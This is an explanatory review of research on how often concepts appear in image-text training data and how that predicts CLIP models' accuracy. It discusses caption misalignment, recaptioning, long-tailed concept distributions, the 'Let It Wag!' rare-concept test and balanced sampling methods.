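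A CLIP model trained only on these pairs showed the same log-linear trend. This is useful evidence because the researchers had deliberately changed how often concepts occur, but the web still influenced the synthetic data. Stable Diffusion had learned from captioned web images, and if few of them showed a wormsnake, its synthetic wormsnakes may look wrong. A CLIP model could then do badly on wormsnakes because those images were poor, even if it trained on many of them. Mistral-7B also learned from existing text, so things that people often write about probably appear more often in its captions.

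A sharper test would use concepts that are rare on the web but common in SynthCI-30M, or vice versa. If accuracy depends on the number of training examples, it should follow the synthetic counts for these concepts.

### New combinations of familiar objects

Counting concepts one at a time misses new combinations of familiar concepts. A model may have trained on many images of dogs and many of pianos but none of a dog with a piano. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues used Udandarao's counting method to study such cases in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025). Three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2024 paper.

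They took 945 nouns from the two retrieval datasets and looked for test examples whose objects each occurred in the training data, but never all together in the same pair. When the task was to find an image from its caption, 17–44% of the examples met this condition, depending on the training data. To predict whether the model would succeed, they used the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

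f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

If "dog" occurs 10,000 times and "piano" 100 times, the geometric mean is 1,000 and the ordinary mean is 5,050, so the rare object has much more influence on the geometric mean. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the two logarithms, so using it naturally extends the single-concept trend.

Wiedemer and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability of a correct match from f_avg. Success rose steadily with f_avg, levelling off only for the best models, which were already close to perfect. When finding images from captions, models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. Success also rose with f_avg for the model trained on SynthCI-30M.

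This suggests that the models learn about objects separately and don't need to have trained on a whole scene. But many of the combinations counted as new probably did appear in the training data. For example, a photo of a dog beside a piano captioned "our dog Max" doesn't count as a combination, because the caption leaves out the piano. Retrieval is also a lenient test, because a result in the top ten counts as a success and a model can find the right picture by matching the dog and the piano separately, without capturing how the two relate.

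### Does frequency determine performance?

The full title of the 2024 paper ends "Pretraining Concept Frequency Determines Multimodal Model Performance". The earlier workshop paper called frequency "predictive" of performance, which fits the evidence better because nobody in the main study changed how often a concept occurred and measured the result.

One alternative explanation is that rare concepts tend to appear in harder tests. The plots average over 17 classification datasets that differ greatly in difficulty. In CIFAR-10, a model chooses between ten everyday things that are common on the web, such as cats and ships, while in one of the bird datasets it chooses between 200 species, most of them rare. Rare concepts would score lower even if the number of examples made no difference, because they have to be told apart from more lookalikes. The controls for similar images and synthetic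 data use the same tests, so they don't remove this problem. Plotting each dataset separately would reduce it.

The nearest thing to an intervention is the training experiment in *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining*. Its researchers drew 20,480 pairs at random, then picked 4,096 of them for each training batch so that no concept dominated. They built the batch one pair at a time, always adding the pair with the highest score:

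score = (1/m) · Σ [(t − n)/t + 1/F]

Here m is the number of concepts in the image, t is the most times a concept should appear in the batch, n is how often it has appeared so far, and F is how often it appears among the 20,480 pairs. The sum covers only concepts that have appeared fewer than t times. A pair scores highly if its concepts are still scarce in the batch, with a bonus for concepts that are rare among the 20,480 pairs.

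With the original captions, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B-32 model from 17.3% to 21.9%. On "Let It Wag!", a test of rare concepts, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 7.5%. Both models were evaluated on the same tests, so differences in dataset difficulty can't explain the gains.

But the balanced training changed more than frequency. It repeated some pairs up to five times, while the ordinary training used each pair once. It also changed which captions appeared together in a batch, and CLIP learns by telling those captions apart.

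Ghosh and colleagues ran a second comparison that helps separate these effects. They selected a balanced fifth of the data in advance and trained on it five times over. The resulting model reached only 18.2% on ImageNet and 5.3% on "Let It Wag!", so repetition and a more even overall mix of concepts gave little benefit by themselves. Most of the gain seems to come from balancing every batch, or from drawing on the full dataset while doing so. The experiment is good evidence that balancing batches helps, but weaker evidence that a concept's total count determines its accuracy.

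A small test in the SynthCLIP study provides more direct evidence. Hammoud and colleagues chose ten classes from their concept list whose names they could not find in the captions of CC-12M. An ordinary CLIP model trained on CC-12M scored 44.18% on these classes, and a model trained on an equal number of synthetic pairs scored 60.04%. The model trained on synthetic pairs was much worse on ImageNet overall (18.5% against 33.6%), so its lead on the ten classes probably comes from having examples of them in its training data. Still, ten classes are very few, and the two models shared no training data.

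A cleaner experiment would delete half the pairs for a random selection of concepts and retrain the same model with everything else unchanged. If the CC-12M line describes cause and effect, accuracy on those concepts should fall by 10.8 × log₁₀ 2, or about 3 points, and accuracy on the others should stay roughly the same.

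## Finding mismatched captions and rare concepts

Udandarao and colleagues had searched captions and images separately, so they could also check how often the two disagree.

### The misalignment degree

For each image-text pair, their algorithm lists the concepts that the tagger found in the image and the concepts that the word search found in the caption. If the two lists share nothing, it counts the pair as misaligned. If Aᵢ is the set of concepts in image i, Bᵢ is the set in its caption and N is the number of pairs in the dataset, then

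misalignment degree = (number of pairs with Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ = ∅) / N

A single shared concept is enough for a pair to pass, which makes the test easy to fool. The three pairs below are invented.

| Caption | What the image shows | Concepts in caption | Concepts in image | Counted as | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry cake recipe | A bicycle | strawberry, cake | bicycle | Misaligned | Yes |
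| Our golden retriever at ten weeks | A golden retriever puppy | golden retriever | dog | Misaligned | No |
| Hot-air balloon in a blue sky | A church on a clear day | balloon, sky | church, sky | Aligned | No |

The golden retriever's caption is accurate, but it fails because the algorithm doesn't match "golden retriever" with "dog". The church passes because "sky" is on both lists, even though the caption is about something else. Longer captions are more likely to pass because each extra noun is another chance of a match.

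As written, the algorithm also counts a pair as misaligned when the searches found no concept at all, which would include a well-captioned photo of something outside the 4,029 concepts. It isn't clear whether the researchers' own program did this. If it did, their figure for LAION-400M implies that nearly 95% of its pairs share a detected concept, which is surprisingly high for a search limited to nouns and a tagger with a strict threshold.

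### Results and the human check

| Dataset | Misaligned pairs | Misalignment degree | Human check of 200 pairs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 557,683 | 16.81% | 18.0% | ±5.3 points |
| CC-12M | 2,143,784 | 17.25% | 14.5% | ±4.9 points |
| YFCC-15M | 5,409,248 | 36.48% | 40.5% | ±6.8 points |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 23,104,076 | 14.34% | Not checked | – |
| LAION-400M | 21,996,097 | 5.31% | 7.0% | ±3.5 points |

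YFCC-15M has by far the highest rate of mismatch. Udandarao and colleagues attribute this to a lack of filtering for text quality, and note that people on Flickr often describe the context of a photo rather than what it shows. The builders of CC-3M and CC-12M at least compared each caption with automatic tags for its image, and these datasets have less than half as much mismatch.

LAION-400M's low figure is probably due partly to its CLIP filter, which removed poorly matched pairs. But Schuhmann and colleagues did not test this by measuring mismatch before and after filtering. There is also some reason to doubt it, because LAION-Aesthetics has a misalignment degree nearly three times as high, even though its English pairs passed a similar, slightly looser filter. Its figure may be higher because a selection of attractive pictures includes more artworks whose titles don't describe them. The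 version that Udandarao and colleagues used may also include captions in other languages, where a search for English nouns would find very little.

For the human check, the researchers looked at 200 random pairs from each of the other four datasets and labelled a pair misaligned if the caption was irrelevant to the image. If a share p of n pairs is misaligned, the margin of error is about

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

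For CC-3M, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or 5.3 percentage points, so the true share of mismatched pairs is probably between 13% and 23%. The algorithm's figures for all four datasets fall within the margins. The samples are large enough to confirm that YFCC-15M has the most mismatch and LAION-400M probably the least, but too small to rank CC-3M against CC-12M, which the algorithm and the human check put in opposite orders. Changpinyo and colleagues had reported that captions fit clearly better in CC-3M than in CC-12M.

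Similar totals don't show that the algorithm flagged the right pairs, because false alarms like the golden retriever can offset misses like the church. In the CC-3M sample, the researchers judged 36 captions irrelevant, and an algorithm that flags 16.81% of pairs would flag about 34. These could be nearly the same pairs, but if the algorithm had picked its 34 at random, only about 6 of them would be among the 36.

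The researchers could have settled this by checking how the algorithm classified each pair they labelled, but they report only the totals. The question matters because they released their lists of misaligned pairs to help others clean up the datasets, and someone who deletes those pairs might lose many good captions.

Their main result doesn't depend on the answer, because performance also followed the log-linear trend when they counted concepts only in captions or only in images.

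### Rewriting the captions

One remedy for bad captions is recaptioning, in which a model writes new ones. Udandarao and colleagues describe it in their slides as a simple and efficient way to improve data quality. Members of the group later recaptioned all 128 million pairs in DataConcept using Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text. They gave it the original caption and the list of detected concepts, and asked for a brief caption that used the relevant details. One photo of a person in front of a bronze bull was originally captioned "Rule". The new caption describes the person, the statue and the cobblestone street.

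*Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* compares the two sets of captions. The table gives scores in per cent for a CLIP ViT-B-32 model trained with random sampling. The last row comes from a separate experiment that kept only the 30% of pairs with the best image-caption match, as scored by OpenAI's CLIP. That experiment apparently used the original captions.

| Training data | ImageNet | Average classification | Average retrieval | "Let It Wag!" |
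|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | 17.3 | 28.2 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| Rewritten captions | 21.7 | 33.0 | 32.6 | 5.9 |
| Best-matching 30% | 27.3 | 35.7 | 18.9 | 10.7 |

Rewriting more than doubled the retrieval score, but fixing mismatched captions may not account for the whole gain, because rewriting also changed good captions and changed more than accuracy. The new captions have a median of about 34 words, compared with 6 for the originals. Many of the originals were in other languages, such as Chinese or Russian, while the new ones are mostly in English, the language of the tests. The new captions also add information from the image tagger, the object detector and Qwen2-VL-7B itself. The retrieval tests use sentences that describe a scene, and the new captions resemble these much more than a typical product name does.

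The supplement to *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* reports that the new captions contain the exact names of detected concepts 51.17% of the time, up from 3.89%. Some increase was almost inevitable because the prompt listed those names.

The filtering experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of mismatch because it didn't change the captions' wording. Filtering raised ImageNet accuracy more than rewriting did, but improved retrieval much less. This suggests that poorly matched pairs harm training, and that much of the retrieval gain from rewriting came from longer, more descriptive captions. But filtering isn't a clean test either, because the filter may also have removed good captions in languages that OpenAI's CLIP handles badly, and training repeated the remaining pairs about three times.

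Rewriting captions barely helped with the rare concepts in "Let It Wag!", probably because a model can only add a rare name to a caption if it recognises the thing or relies on a tag that names it. For a picture of a small animal in a jar, the tags included "silky pocket mouse", but the new caption called the animal "possibly a mouse or a rat".

### The long tail

Over two-thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted occur at almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. The distribution has a long tail, and DataConcept has one too. The ten most common concepts in DataConcept, led by "man", "woman" and "flower", account for about 18% of its 486 million boxes, and only 86 of its 12,253 concepts have more than a million boxes each.

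The two-thirds figure partly reflects the method, because the list contains hundreds of bird species, car models and aircraft variants, and the caption search misses many examples of them. But exact-name searches don't fully explain the tail. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* reports a long tail in LAION even after counting synonyms, and links it to CLIP's accuracy of below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, such as the night snake.

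The builders of MetaCLIP, another training dataset, tried to balance it by keeping no more than 20,000 pairs for each search term, but Udandarao and colleagues still found a long tail in it. In their slides, they explain that some things appear under several names, such as "sneaker" and "running shoes", and that common things appear alongside rare ones, as trees do with woodpeckers. Imbalance may also harm CLIP less than other models. Wen, Zhao and colleagues found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP handles it notably better than supervised learning, which trains on labelled classes.

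Udandarao and colleagues also measured how closely the concept counts in different datasets agree, and report these correlations:

| | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| CC-12M | – | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| YFCC-15M | – | – | 0.76 |

They conclude that the web itself produces the long tail, whatever method people use to collect the data. If so, gathering more web data will add examples of rare concepts only slowly.

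The individual figures don't quite fit together, though. CC-3M and CC-12M, which come from similar pipelines, correlate less with each other than either does with the Flickr data. In fact, if two datasets correlate with a third at 0.96 and 0.97 over the same concepts, their correlation with each other must be at least

0.96 × 0.97 − √((1 − 0.96²)(1 − 0.97²)) ≈ 0.86

The table gives 0.79, which is too low for rounding to explain. The researchers may have used a different set of concepts for each pair of datasets, for example by leaving out zero counts, or one of the numbers may be wrong. The general conclusion would probably hold either way.

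### "Let It Wag!"

Because the same concepts are rare across datasets, one test of rare concepts can be useful for many models. Udandarao and colleagues built such a test from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M and called it "Let It Wag!". They downloaded images from Flickr, DuckDuckGo and Bing, keeping only those from after January 2023 to reduce overlap with training data. They then removed outliers and near-duplicates automatically, checked the remaining images by hand, and balanced the classes. The test has about 130,000 images, or nearly 450 per concept.

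The researchers write that they removed concepts with a count of zero, so that every concept in the test would have at least one detected example in LAION-400M. But their statistics for the test include three such concepts, among them the red-necked grebe. Either some stayed in the test or the statistics come from an earlier version of the list.

The median count is 97.5, and the most frequent concepts, "partridge" and "bank swallow", have 9,489 matched pairs each. Some concepts in the test, such as the bank swallow, may be rare only under the name the researchers searched for. Others, such as the ladle and the Scottish terrier, are fairly familiar.

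All 40 CLIP-type models the researchers tested did worse on "Let It Wag!" than on ImageNet. Five of them are below, with accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Model | ImageNet | "Let It Wag!" | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | ViT-B-16 | 57.77 | 20.97 | 36.80 |
| OpenAI's dataset | ViT-L-14 | 75.54 | 45.31 | 30.23 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B-32 | 66.55 | 41.79 | 24.76 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG-14 | 80.09 | 63.54 | 16.55 |
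| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H-14 | 83.44 | 71.91 | 11.53 |

Udandarao and colleagues describe the drop as up to 20 points, but it exceeds 20 points for 26 of the 40 models in their full table. The drop tends to shrink as models get bigger. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet goes with about 1.58 extra points on "Let It Wag!".

Rarity may not explain the whole drop, because "Let It Wag!" includes many finches, warblers and aircraft that are hard to tell apart. A second test of 290 common concepts, with images collected the same way and just as many lookalikes, would be a fairer comparison than ImageNet.

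The researchers made this kind of comparison for text-to-image models. They generated pictures of the 25 rarest concepts in the test and of 25 frequent ones, then used an image-recognition model to find the most similar real photos. For Stable Diffusion XL, the closest photo showed the right concept 13 percentage points less often for rare concepts than for frequent ones. The gap was 11 points for Stable Diffusion v2 and 8 for Dreamlike Photoreal. With only 25 concepts in each group, a few outliers could account for much of these gaps.

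Changing the training data gives more direct evidence that the mix of examples matters. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training*, sorted training images into clusters that look alike, so they didn't need a list of concepts or a caption search. They then drew more often from small clusters and less often from large ones. If cluster i has cᵢ images and each pass through the data uses T in total, the number drawn from it is

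Sᵢ = T · cᵢ^α / Σⱼ cⱼ^α

With α = 1 this is ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0 every cluster contributes equally. They chose α = 0.2, so a cluster 1,000 times as large as another supplies only about four times as many images.

Compared with drawing a new random sample for each pass, this raised a ViT-B/16 model's accuracy from 36.2% to 46.5% on "Let It Wag!" and from 66.2% to 69.2% on ImageNet. The much larger gain on "Let It Wag!" suggests that a shortage of examples had limited the model's accuracy on rare concepts, though Liang and colleagues did not count how many extra examples each concept received. In a smaller trial, accuracy on "Let It Wag!" was 20.2% with α = 0.2, 19.5% with all clusters treated equally, and 13.4% with ordinary random sampling.
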